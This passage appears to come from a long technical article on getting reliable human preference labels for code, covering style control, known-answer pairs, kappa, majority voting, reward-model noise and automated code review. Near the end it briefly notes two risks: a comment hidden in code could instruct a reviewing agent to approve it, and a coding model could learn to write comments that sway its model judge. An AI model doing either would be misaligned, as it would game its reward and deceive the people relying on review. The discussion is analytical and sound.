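Here d is the difference in a feature such as length, and c is how strongly that feature sways votes. The program estimates c together with the models' scores, and the leaderboard then ranks models by the scores alone. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this adjustment to the chat leaderboard that Arena now runs, to explain why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. Arena reports that length mattered most and formatting such as bold text mattered less. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time.

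The adjustment can change who wins. These are two models' coding ratings from September 2025, as listed in *SWE-IF*:

| Model | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1468 | 1470 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 1430 | 1481 |

On this scale, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Gemini's predicted share of the vote when compared with Claude therefore falls from 55% to 48%.

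But the formula treats padding and useful length the same way. If answers are longer because they handle more unusual inputs, and voters prefer them for that reason, the adjustment removes some of the credit those answers deserve. Arena acknowledges a similar problem with its control for positive tone, since that tone may accompany better answers.

An estimated effect also need not reflect anything voters noticed. In Copilot Arena, slower models had a small disadvantage after adjustment (coefficient −0.17), even though users saw both suggestions at the same time and couldn't tell which had taken longer. This may be chance, since the 95% interval runs from −0.33 to 0.00, or slower models may have differed in some other way.

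Statistical control for style corrects averages but doesn't change individual labels, so if a voter chose a faulty program for its comments, that vote stays in the dataset. Someone training a reward model could include length as an input during training and leave it out when scoring, but this wouldn't reveal the bug that the voter missed.

Asking reviewers to rate each quality separately doesn't guarantee that they will notice more errors. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji replaced a single overall rating with separate ones. Evaluations by models improved significantly, particularly on factual accuracy, but those by crowd workers did not improve significantly.

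## How to check whether reviewers' labels can be trusted

In a dataset, a vote for a faulty program with good comments looks the same as a vote for a program that works. More votes won't reveal the difference, so a designer has to build four checks into the labelling from the start: pairs with known answers, an option for reviewers to say they see no difference, some pairs shown twice, and a sample judged again by specialists.

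### Mixing in known-answer pairs

Each quality needs its own pairs with known answers, because a reviewer who judges correctness well may judge speed or security badly. For speed, the designer can pair two correct programs whose running times clearly differ. For security, they can pair a vulnerable program with a repaired one and confirm that an attack works only on the vulnerable one. For correctness, they can plant a bug in a working program, as McAleese and colleagues did. Those researchers also trained models to tell altered programs from unaltered ones, and small models did poorly, which suggests that the alterations left no obvious trace. But the planted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than those reviewers had found in ordinary ChatGPT answers, so a detection rate for planted bugs may not hold for natural ones.

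In half of the pairs, the better sample should be the less tidy one, as with `last` and `last_items`, so that a reviewer who always picks the tidier code scores 50%. The designer should also compare each reviewer's accuracy on the two halves. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time when the working program is tidier and 55% of the time when it isn't averages a respectable 75%, but relies heavily on tidiness. A few pairs should have no difference in the quality being judged, to catch reviewers who report one anyway.

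Easy attention checks remove careless reviewers, but they don't test whether a reviewer knows enough to judge code. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, asked 106 people to rate chat answers as text or as speech. The study began with a check that asked people to choose between a coherent answer and a nonsensical one, and twelve people failed. A reviewer could pass a check like this without knowing what SQL injection is.

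The number of known-answer pairs limits how precisely the designer can measure accuracy. If reviewers get a share p of n pairs right, the 95% margin of error is roughly:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

| Share right | Margin with 200 pairs | Margin with 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | ±4.9 points | ±9.9 points |
| 70% | ±6.4 points | ±12.7 points |
| 53% | ±6.9 points | ±13.8 points |

With 200 pairs, a designer can easily tell an accuracy of 85% from 70%, but can't tell 53% from guessing. Dividing the 200 pairs among four qualities leaves 50 for each and doubles the margin of error. Scores for individual reviewers are even less precise. The score of someone who gets 17 of 20 pairs right has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. Ten reviewers judging the same 20 pairs also provide less information than judgments of 200 different pairs, because all ten can get the same unusually hard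 pair wrong.

### Allowing "no difference"

Suppose that out of 100 security pairs, reviewers correctly see which sample is safer in 23, get it wrong in 3 and miss the difference in 74, roughly as the developers in Liu and colleagues' experiment did. If reviewers have to choose anyway, they will probably pick whichever sample looks better. Suppose this is the insecure one in 60% of the missed pairs. The number of correct labels is then:

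23 + 0.4 × 74 = about 53

In the Bradley–Terry formula, a vote share of p corresponds to a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)). When 53% of votes favour the secure code, the gap is only 0.12, compared with 1.73 when 85% of labels are right. The dataset still contains the 23 correct judgments, but nobody can separate them from the votes based on how the code looks.

If reviewers can answer "no difference" and the training program drops those answers, 26 votes remain, of which 23 (88%) are right, and the gap is 2.04. If the program instead counts each "no difference" as half a vote for each sample, as BigCodeArena's leaderboard does with ties, the share falls to 60% and the gap to 0.41.

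Some reviewers may answer "no difference" to avoid work. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgments, individual experts called between 0% and 25.7% of pairs a tie, and those who called more ties agreed less with the group. Pairs with known answers show whether a reviewer's ties are reasonable. For example, "no difference" is correct for two equally fast programs but wrong if one is a thousand times faster.

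### Repeating pairs in the opposite order

People don't always make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of chat answers again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", so the researchers used only the "much better" labels to test models.

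To see what 68% means, suppose a reviewer has a usual choice for each pair and makes it with probability c each time, independently. The chance that two votes match is:

c² + (1 − c)²

This equals 68% when c is 80%. So about one vote in five would go against the reviewer's own usual preference, whether or not that preference is right.

Swapping the two samples for the repeat also shows whether position affects the vote. Suppose a reviewer picks the same sample both times in 60 of 100 repeated pairs, the left side both times in 30 and the right side both times in 10. Inconsistency alone would divide the last 40 about equally between left and right, so the surplus on the left suggests that the reviewer tends to favor that side. Broukhim and colleagues found the opposite tendency when people saw answers one after the other, with the second rated slightly higher. The designer should leave a few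 days between the two showings, or reviewers may remember their answer.

### Having specialists judge a sample again

Specialists should judge without a time limit and without seeing the earlier labels, and they should be able to run the code. A second review without new evidence can repeat the first mistake. When ChatGPT answers labelled "flawless" were reviewed again, reviewers who didn't see a model's criticism found far fewer problems than those who did.

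At least part of the sample should be random, because only a random sample gives a fair estimate of the overall error rate. The sample must include pairs on which every reviewer agreed. Designers often send specialists only the disputed pairs, so they miss the errors that every reviewer made. After the random part, specialists can judge disputed pairs, pairs that reviewers finished unusually fast, or any other group that looks suspicious.

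McAleese and colleagues had a more experienced person review randomly chosen tasks, covering 14% of the typical contractor's work. Specialists make mistakes too, so they should also get some pairs with known answers, without being told which ones.

### Why agreement is not accuracy

Many datasets report how often reviewers agree, since this requires no known answers. Broukhim and colleagues cite figures of 73–77% for summaries of text, 63% for chat answers judged on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 60% for music. Two people who toss coins agree half the time, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

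kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 pairs for security:

| | Reviewer 2 picks left | Reviewer 2 picks right |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 picks left | 40 | 10 |
| Reviewer 1 picks right | 10 | 40 |

If two reviewers agree on 80 of 100 pairs and each picks left half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. Researchers usually regard this as good agreement. Zhuo and colleagues describe the agreement between voters and each of two experts as substantial, with kappas of 0.61 and 0.72.

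Now suppose that the vulnerable program was the tidier one in most of these pairs. Both reviewers chose the vulnerable program in 70 of the 80 pairs on which they agreed, as they might if neither knew that `find_payslips` was open to attack. They were both right on the other 10, and one of them was right on each of the 20 disputed pairs. Their average accuracy is 20%, but kappa is still 0.6 because its formula doesn't use the right answers.

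Agreement between reviewers sets limits on their accuracy. When two reviewers disagree about which of two programs is safer, one is right and the other is wrong. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, their average accuracy must therefore be between 10% and 90%.

Kappa can also be low when reviewers hardly ever disagree. In *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of how assistants use what they remember about a user, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs in a quality check and the other accepted 199. They agreed on 99.5% of the pairs, but because they accepted almost every pair, the agreement expected by chance was also 99.5%, so kappa was zero. It makes sense to publish the table of counts along with kappa.

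Clearer questions can raise agreement. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) asked annotators first whether each of two answers was correct and then which was better. After the researchers improved the instructions, the share of answers on which all three annotators agreed about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. McAleese and colleagues' contractors likewise agreed more about whether a criticism mentioned a particular bug than about whether it was comprehensive. When agreement rises, reviewers may have become more accurate, or they may just be applying the same mistaken rule more consistently. Researchers can tell which by comparing reviewers' scores on known-answer pairs before and after the change.

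### When a majority vote helps

If each of three independent reviewers is right with probability p, the earlier formula for a correct majority simplifies to:

3p² − 2p³

| Each reviewer is right | Majority of three | Majority of nine |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78% | 90% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 27% |

Adding reviewers thus makes good judgments better and bad ones worse, with the turning point at 50%.

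But a reviewer's chance of being right, p, varies from pair to pair. Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time on three quarters of the pairs, and only 10% of the time on the rest, where attractive code contains a fault that is hard to see. Each reviewer is still right 70% of the time on average. But a majority of three is right on about 74% of the pairs, instead of the 78% expected if each reviewer were right 70% of the time on every pair, and adding reviewers cannot raise this above 75%. *Odds Law* (2026) proves more generally that as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which each voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

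Programmers met this problem earlier, when they tried to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the versions vote on each result. Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. According to course notes from the University of Washington, they found that similar errors often appeared in the separate versions. People who work from the same specification find the same parts of it difficult, and reviewers who read the same request probably do too.

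Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured shared errors among nine AI models from seven model families. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, saying whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

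All nine models were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When the models were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if their errors were independent. Weighting the votes by each model's accuracy barely helped. On a similar dataset, the best single model was right 84.2% of the time, while the panel was right 77.7% of the time.

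Kohli's equivalent figure for people was higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, so people seem to share fewer errors than models do. However, this study treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so an error that most people share would have counted as correct.

Averaging works much better when reviewers differ in taste. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, one person's rating of a text answer had a reliability of 0.24, where 1 is perfect, while the average of about nine people's ratings reached 0.74. If the aim is to learn how many comments programmers like to see in code, nine reviewers per pair may well be worth the money.

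### Confidence and explanations

In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) tested whether 86 Python programmers knew when their judgments were wrong. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result meets some condition. The programmers read a short function and said whether an AI-written assertion described its results correctly. Each judged ten assertions, because attention faded after that in a pilot.

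The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, but their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. One incorrect assertion looked like a sensible check on a function that returns the elements shared by two lists, but it failed when an element appeared twice in the first list. As with the zero case in `last_items`, a reader notices the fault only by thinking of the right input. With poor explanations, the programmers were less accurate than with good ones and more confident than with none. A designer should therefore test reviewers on both working and faulty samples, since reviewers who accept nearly everything will do well on the working ones.

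A reviewer's confidence may not indicate how thoroughly they checked the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) surveyed scientists who program and found that the number of ways they said they checked AI-written code was unrelated to how confident they were in evaluating it.

Asking reviewers to explain their choices is a weak check on their labels, because people can explain choices they never made. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between chat answers and then justified each choice on a new page. Four times per person, that page showed the rejected answer labelled as their choice. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One praised the swapped answer as "specific and accurate", although it contained factual errors. Programmers might notice more swaps, since the page showed only one answer and nobody was comparing code. Still, an input on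 which the program fails is much stronger evidence for a vote than a fluent justification.

Confidence ratings can still be useful if the designer tests them on pairs with known answers. If reviewers are right on 90% of the pairs they feel sure about and 60% of the others, low confidence is a good reason to send a pair to a specialist. If both figures are 75%, confidence doesn't help predict accuracy. The designer should test each quality separately, since the developers in Liu and colleagues' study were very confident about security more often than about speed but scored lower on security.

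### Comparisons against separate ratings

The claim that people compare more reliably than they rate goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone. *Comparative Separation* (2026) cites his law of comparative judgment in a software engineering setting. *Howzat?* (2024), which evaluates hints for novice programmers, gives the usual explanation that a rating depends on each person's own standards, while a comparison doesn't need a scale.

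In the aesthetic study, experts who rated items separately from 1 to 5 used the scale differently. Their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of extreme scores they gave ranged from 10% to 81%. Their rankings correlated more closely with the group's when they compared items (0.78 to 0.92) than when they rated them separately (0.71 to 0.87). Comparison can also help models judge code. In *CriterAlign*, a model that scored each answer separately against a list of criteria correctly predicted 47.5% to 50.3% of people's votes, depending on how the researchers combined the scores. A similar method that compared the answers on each criterion correctly predicted 61.8%.

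But comparing answers doesn't make up for a judge's lack of knowledge. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) found that the model judges of early 2025 compared software answers inaccurately and inconsistently, and that methods that scored single answers badly tended to compare badly too. The findings in favour of comparison also concern consistency or agreement with votes, so they don't show that people judge the correctness of code more accurately when they compare two pieces than when they assess one alone.

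Comparison is probably better for readability and style, where standards differ from person to person. For correctness and security, it helps to have reviewers judge each sample before comparing them, as the annotators for *Multimodal RewardBench* did, so they can also report a fault that both samples share.

### How each failure shows in the data

| Failure | What the designer sees |
|---|---|
| Missed difference | Many "no difference" answers on pairs that do differ; with a forced choice, votes that follow tidiness |
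| Wrong choice | Votes for the worse sample on known-answer pairs, often the same vote when the pair returns |
| Difference of taste | Reviewers who disagree with each other but repeat their own choices |
| Carelessness | Different choices on repeated pairs, very short times and failures on easy pairs |
| Position habit | Votes that stay on the same side when the samples swap places |
| Shared blind spot | High agreement but low accuracy, and unanimous labels that specialists overturn |

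No single check identifies all of these. Low agreement, for example, could come from taste or carelessness, and only the repeated pairs can distinguish the two. Consistent choices don't prove a reviewer is right, since someone who believes `set(b)` is always fast will prefer `common_rebuilt` every time.

### What label errors do to a reward model

Random errors in the labels weaken the preference a reward model learns but usually don't reverse it. If reviewers would choose the better program 85% of the time and a fault in the website then reverses 10% of the votes at random, the better program's share falls to 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.1 = 78%. The Bradley–Terry gap between the programs shrinks from 1.73 to 1.27, but the better program still scores higher.

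In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained on chat data with accurate labels scored 84.3% on a standard benchmark. After the researchers replaced half of the labels with random ones, it still scored 75.7%.

This robustness can hide damage. Wu swapped up to 50% of the labels in a chat dataset and trained reward models on it. With 10% swapped, the smaller model's accuracy at picking the preferred answer fell by only 0.9 points. But the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster, and halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong. For a larger model, it halved at about 33%. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, so it changes little until the gaps are close to zero.

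Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. With half the labels swapped, the chosen answers were no better than random ones, but the reward model's scores kept rising as it chose from more answers. A designer who watched only those scores would think training was going well.

It also matters which labels are wrong. When Wu swapped 30% of the labels, swapping those on the pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed what the models learned, while swapping those on the pairs with the largest gaps did little harm. Real errors are probably more like the small-gap case, because people disagree more about complex or ambiguous requests, as *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out.

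Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones because a reward model can learn the pattern. The gap of 0.12 for security assumed a network that could detect only whether code was secure. A real network also receives names and comments as input. These decided every vote in the 74 missed pairs, so the network would learn to reward attractive code. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that reward models trained on a mixture of conflicting preferences tended to learn superficial features such as text format.

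A trained model can help find bad labels. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed every label that a reward model's scores contradicted, 25% of one public dataset and 20% of another, and a chat model trained on the reversed labels improved more than one trained on the originals. Reversing labels automatically is risky for code, because if a reward model has learned to score commented code higher, its scores will contradict the votes of reviewers who weren't swayed by comments. Running both programs on a few more inputs would often show whether the label was correct.

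## Dividing the work among reviewers, tests and tools

A designer can prevent many wrong labels by asking reviewers only what they can judge and leaving the rest to tests, measurements and tools. This table divides the work quality by quality:

| Quality | What a short comparison can settle | Better signal | What the better signal misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional correctness | Faults that show on the screen, and what the user meant by an ambiguous request | A test suite that people have checked | Inputs and behaviour that nobody thought to test |
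| Security | Little, unless reviewers know the type of fault | Exploit tests, and warnings that a specialist has confirmed | Attacks that nobody tried, and access rules that depend on the organisation |
| Speed | Delays long enough for a user to notice | Running time or instruction counts on realistic inputs | Other inputs, and whether the difference matters |
| Maintainability | Visible repetition and deep nesting | Other developers changing the code | Any change except the one they made |
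| Readability | Which sample most readers find easier | Questions about what the code does | Behaviour that the questions don't cover |
| Style | Which amount of commenting people like | A linter, for conventions that someone has written down | Whether a comment is true or a name is apt |

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks for a function that lists the orders of every customer whose name contains a given word. A coding model writes eight programs, which make 28 possible pairs. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, three developers together spent 23.4 minutes on a pair, so at that rate 28 pairs would take almost 11 hours. The designer can do most of the work without them:

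1. Run the tests. Three programs fail, and five remain.
2. Scan for vulnerabilities. An analyser flags two of the five for putting the user's text into a database command. An exploit test succeeds against one of them, and a specialist finds that the other warning is a false alarm. Four programs remain.
3. Measure speed, if it matters. This shop has 50,000 customers, and one program queries the database separately for each. It takes 20 seconds, while the others take less than one. Three programs remain.
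4. Ask reviewers one named question. The designer puts the last three programs through a formatter and asks three reviewers "Which is easier to read?", with "no difference" as an option. Three pairs take them about 70 minutes.

The rejected programs still provide labels, because each step also shows which program is better in the pairs it separates:

| What settles the pair | Pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
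| Tests | 15 | More correct |
| Exploit test | 4 | More secure |
| Timing | 3 | Faster |
| Reviewers | 3 | Easier to read, or no difference |
| Nothing, because both programs failed the tests | 3 | None |

The designer should store the name of the quality with each label. A program that fails a test may still be more readable than one that passes. If the label records only that the passing program is better, a reward model trained on it would learn that the passing program is also more readable.

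Each step can also improve the one before it. The vulnerable program passed the tests only because none of them used a name like O'Brien, whose apostrophe would have broken the database command. Adding that name to the tests would catch similar programs at the first step. A specialist should also look at a few of the rejected programs, because the tests may be wrong.

### A gate or a weighted sum

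In this scheme, correctness is a gate: a program that fails any test is out, however good it is otherwise. A designer could instead add the qualities together, for example like this:

score = 0.7 × share of tests passed + 0.3 × presentation

Suppose a suite of ten tests includes one that exposes the fault in `last_items`, and reviewers rate presentation from 0 to 1:

| Function | Tests passed | Presentation | Weighted sum | Score with a gate |
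|---|---|---|---|---|
| `last_items` (faulty) | 9 of 10 | 0.95 | 0.915 | 0 |
| `last` (correct) | 10 of 10 | 0.45 | 0.835 | 0.45 |

The faulty function wins the weighted sum, although tests count for more than twice as much as presentation. If w is the weight on tests, the correct function wins only when:

w × (1 − 0.9) > (1 − w) × (0.95 − 0.45)

This requires w to exceed 83%. A more thorough suite can make the problem worse. If the suite has 100 tests and still only one exposes the fault, `last_items` passes 99% of them, and w has to exceed 98%.

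Training a coding model on this sum would also give it the wrong incentive. Fixing how `last_items` handles zero would add 0.07 to its score, while improving the names and comments in `last` could add 0.15.

A single bad test used as a gate eliminates every correct program that fails it, whereas in the weighted sum above it would lower a program's score by only 0.07. A signal should therefore be a gate only if the designer has good reason to trust it. Raw analyser warnings don't qualify, because too many are false alarms. For speed, a limit such as "under one second" is more sensible than rewarding every millisecond saved.

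### Naming the quality in the question

Liu and colleagues trained preference models that take a request, two code samples and a criterion such as security. Removing the criterion made one model about 13% less accurate on security pairs. To get training pairs labelled by criterion without collecting votes, the researchers had a language model read 22,469 changes that programmers had made to Python code. The language model explained each change, discarded the trivial ones and recorded in what respect the new version was better. This produced 20,641 labelled pairs.

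Reviewers also need to know what to look for. In the checklist experiment by Braz and colleagues, reviewers found far more of the security faults when their instructions mentioned security.

In *CriterAlign*, a model judge writes its own criteria for each request. The judge compares the two programs on each criterion and, if they tie, splits the criterion into narrower ones. It then repeats every comparison with the programs in the opposite order and drops any criterion on which its verdict changes. It combines the remaining verdicts without fixed weights, because one large difference in correctness may matter more than several small ones in style. On 3,785 comparisons from BigCodeArena, this method predicted people's choices 66.3% of the time, compared with 60.4% when the same model gave only an overall verdict.

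The criteria explain only part of this gain. The researchers also gave the judge written guidance on what voters tend to care about, which a stronger model had worked out from a separate set of votes. The judge reached 64.4% with this guidance and no criteria, and 62.2% with criteria but no guidance or order check. Such guidance brings a judge's choices closer to those of voters, presumably even where voters overlooked a bug, so it is better suited to questions of taste than to correctness.

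### Whether the quality should decide the training method

Yin, Ni and colleagues (2025) asked in *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* whether different qualities call for different training methods. They compared two methods that train a coding model on pairs of code samples without a reward model. Supervised fine-tuning uses only the better sample of each pair and makes the model more likely to write it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both samples and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

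They give a small example of how fine-tuning and DPO differ. A model writes answers A, B and C with probabilities of 30%, 20% and 50%, and the only label says that A is better than B. Fine-tuning pushes A's probability towards 100%. DPO's penalty falls to zero once B's probability reaches zero, even if A drops to 20% and C rises to 80%. That shift towards C is harmful if A is correct and C is not, but it helps if C is a faster program that nobody had labelled.

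The researchers therefore expected fine-tuning alone to work best where a tool can confirm that an answer is as good as possible, as with correctness, security and the absence of linter warnings. They expected fine-tuning followed by DPO to do better for speed, complexity and length, where a better answer may always exist.

Their results on six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters support the first half of this better than the second. Adding DPO never increased the number of problems solved correctly. They measured speed by counting the problems on which at least one of five attempts was correct and faster than a baseline. By this count, adding DPO helped four models, but each gained only one or two of the 500 test problems, and another model lost 13. A similar count for complexity improved for one of the six models. The clearest benefit was for length, where the share of correct programs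 shorter than the baseline rose for all six.

All the labels came from tests and automatic measurements, so the study doesn't show which method works better for people's votes on matters such as commenting, where there may be no best answer.

### How much of code review tools could do

Two studies estimated how many of the problems that people point out in code review could be found by a static analysis tool instead. The first study's estimate is twice the second's.

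In *Can static analysis tools find more defects?*, Mehrpour and LaToza (2023) collected 1,323 review comments from about 400 projects. For each comment, they wrote a rule that the code had broken and asked whether any type of static analysis could check it in principle. For example, one reviewer wanted to move a function to another file. The researchers turned this into a rule that a method which uses only its own inputs and other utility methods belongs in a utility class. By this standard, tools could find 76% of the problems.

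The 76% is an upper limit. Writing a rule is much easier after a reviewer has found the problem, and the rule might also flag many functions that no reviewer would object to. The researchers left out documentation problems, and they agreed only moderately on which type of tool would suit each rule (a kappa of 0.53). They cite an earlier study in which PMD, a widely used analyser, could detect 16% of the problems reviewers found, and new rule sets could add another 17%.

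Gunawardena, Tempero and Blincoe, in *Concerns identified in code review*, were stricter. They counted a problem as automatable only if a tool could detect it with no false alarms and no misses. Of 417 problems from seven Java projects, 38% met this standard. Existing tools could already find 22%, and simple new rules would cover the other 16%. The share varied enormously by subject:

| Subject | Problems | Automatable |
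|---|---|---|
| Appearance, such as stray spaces | 61 | 61 |
| Documentation of functions and classes | 68 | 37 |
| Naming | 19 | 4 |
| Logic and functionality | 59 | 2 |
| Design | 31 | 0 |

A tool can detect missing documentation, but a person has to read documentation to judge whether it is sufficient. The table supports leaving checks of the code's appearance entirely to tools. The study considered only tools that don't run the code, so it doesn't show that reviewers are the best judges of the other 57 logic problems. Tests might have caught many of them.

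### Giving reviewers an AI-written review

A designer could show reviewers a model's comments and let them make the final decision, instead of dividing the work. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 29 professional developers, who completed 72 reviews of Java and Python programs with planted problems. Developers worked alone in a third of the reviews and started from a review by GPT-4 in another third. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written that review but presented it as a model's work.

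| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found | 50% (median) | 50% (median) | Usually 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers who started from GPT-4's review reported more problems than those working alone, but no more of the planted ones. GPT-4 had found 42% of the planted problems on average, and the developers found few of the rest. They mostly kept to the lines GPT-4 had flagged, whereas those working alone looked in more varied places. The extra problems also tended to be minor. Two outside developers gave GPT-4's additional findings an average severity of 1.6 out of 3, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems.

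The differences in time and confidence could easily be due to chance, with only 24 reviews in each group. But even a complete review showed no sign of saving time, because developers still had to check each comment against the code.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would probably find more of the planted problems, but reviewers might still search only the code it flagged. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the automated review only after they have submitted their own. In a labelling scheme, the designer could record each reviewer's vote, show them the model's comments, and then record a second vote. This keeps the first vote independent of the model, and pairs where reviewers change their vote are good candidates for another test.

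### The case for replacing human review

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues, without new experiments, that coding agents should take over most code review. It argues that agents can do everything people want from review, including finding defects, enforcing conventions and explaining changes to the team. An agent can read the whole project and its history, fix a problem it finds and rerun the tests. Developers at large organisations spend 10–15% of their working hours on review.

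Monperrus is especially critical of having agents write code and people approve it. Agents produce changes faster than people can read them, so reviewers either delay the work or approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. Monperrus would have a separate agent review each change and call in a person when that agent is uncertain or the stakes are high, as with major design decisions or regulated software.

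The point about approval fits the evidence on human reviewers, who miss many faults even when they have plenty of time. The evidence that agents are ready to replace human reviewers is weaker. Monperrus relies heavily on SWE-bench, which measures how well agents write changes, not how well they review them. METR's maintainers would also have rejected about half of the changes that passed that benchmark's tests.

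Direct tests of AI reviewers have given mixed results. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, tried their system on changes that had caused financial losses at a short-video company. At best it found 42% of the key bugs, but about 91% of its comments in that configuration were false alarms or irrelevant. A stricter version lowered that share to 75% but found only 20% of the bugs. The system ran on open models from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current models. In the more recent *JURIST* test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to a perfect judge's score, but that test used self-contained exercises, which are much easier to check than a change to a large project.

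Monperrus also addresses the objection that an agent may approve a faulty change without any sign of doubt, and proposes that several agents must all agree before a change goes in. This makes sense for security, where most of the issues in Echo's comparison came from only one of three models. It helps less with faults that all the agents miss, and the models that Kohli tested shared many of their errors. Another objection is that a comment hidden in the code could instruct the reviewing agent to approve it, which Monperrus concedes nobody has fully solved. This matters for training too, because a coding model rewarded by a model judge could learn to write comments that sway the judge.

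Monperrus describes agents' reviews as deterministic, but model judges can change their answer when nothing changes except the order of the samples. Mokhova and colleagues showed models pairs that differ in matters such as commenting, then swapped the two samples and asked again:

| Model | Chose the same sample both times |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35% |
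| Qwen3-8B | 0% |

Choosing at random would give 50%. Qwen3-8B always chose the same position, whichever sample was there. The test was hard because neither sample was wrong and the models had to choose one, so a model without a clear preference may have chosen by position. People aren't perfectly consistent either. In the repeated comparisons of chat answers, they made the same choice 68% of the time. But it costs little to ask a model judge about every pair in both orders, and the designer can treat a changed answer as "no difference".

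Even with better models, people are still needed to answer questions of taste. A model can predict how many comments programmers like, but only programmers' own choices can show whether the prediction is right. For correctness and security, a model's report of a fault can be as useful as a person's if someone can check it.
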